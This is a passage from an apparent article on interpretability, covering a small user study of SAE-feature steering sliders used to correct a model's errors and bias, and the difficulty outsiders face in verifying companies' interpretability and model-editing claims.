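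Each participant had two tasks. In one, words written on a picture misled the model, and in the other, the model gave a woman a lower-status job title than a man. The participants first saw only a list of SAE features that had contributed to the answer. They then got a slider m for each feature, which changed its activation from a to

a(1 + m).

Setting m to −1 switches the feature off, and setting m to 1 doubles it. A participant could, for example, switch off a "woman" feature and see whether the answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

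All eight participants corrected the model's answers in both tasks, taking an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Before they had the sliders, they could only guess from the list which features mattered. Afterwards, six of them said they trusted an explanation because they had seen the model respond to a change.

However, participants sometimes corrected an answer without understanding the mistake. One fixed the first task in four attempts without recognising that the written words were the problem. Another strengthened features for bananas and cities until the model answered "banana" and "Berlin". This overrides the mistake without removing its cause, much as a model edit can override a fact stored elsewhere.

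The tasks were also easy. Participants saw the correct answer beside each picture, the causes were visible, and nobody failed, so the study could not show whether steering helps with harder problems. Everyone got the sliders second and did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A control group that spent the same time without sliders would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the sliders.

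Three participants worried about unintended effects on other features, and three pointed out that correcting one picture does not show that the same change works on others. One suggested that the tool display the model's overall performance score after each change, so that users could judge whether a local correction was worth its wider effects.

### Claims that outsiders cannot repeat

Companies choose which of their tests to publish, so methods that failed may go unreported. If ten teams try steering in an audit and only the one that finds something writes about it, readers will overestimate how often steering helps. Publishing failures reduces this problem, and Anthropic did so when it reported the financial-crime scenarios where suppression had no effect. But even a complete report of one audit cannot show what auditors would have found without access to the model's activations. A company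 could test this by giving two teams the same model and the same amount of time, but letting only one team see the activations.

Outsiders usually cannot run such a test themselves. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods require access to weights and activations, which companies rarely give for their most powerful models. They also note that the methods require specialised knowledge. Researchers, they add, have little incentive to demonstrate practical uses, because journals and conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss applications as "merely engineering".

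These barriers matter particularly for model editing, where the successful examples that Orgad and colleagues cite come from research papers, not products. They describe targeted repairs to models as "not yet fully practical", and write that alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, still relies on fine-tuning and choosing training data. A convincing report from a deployed product would have to compare how often an edited model and a model with the new fact in its prompt gave the new answer to the same questions, asked in users' own words.
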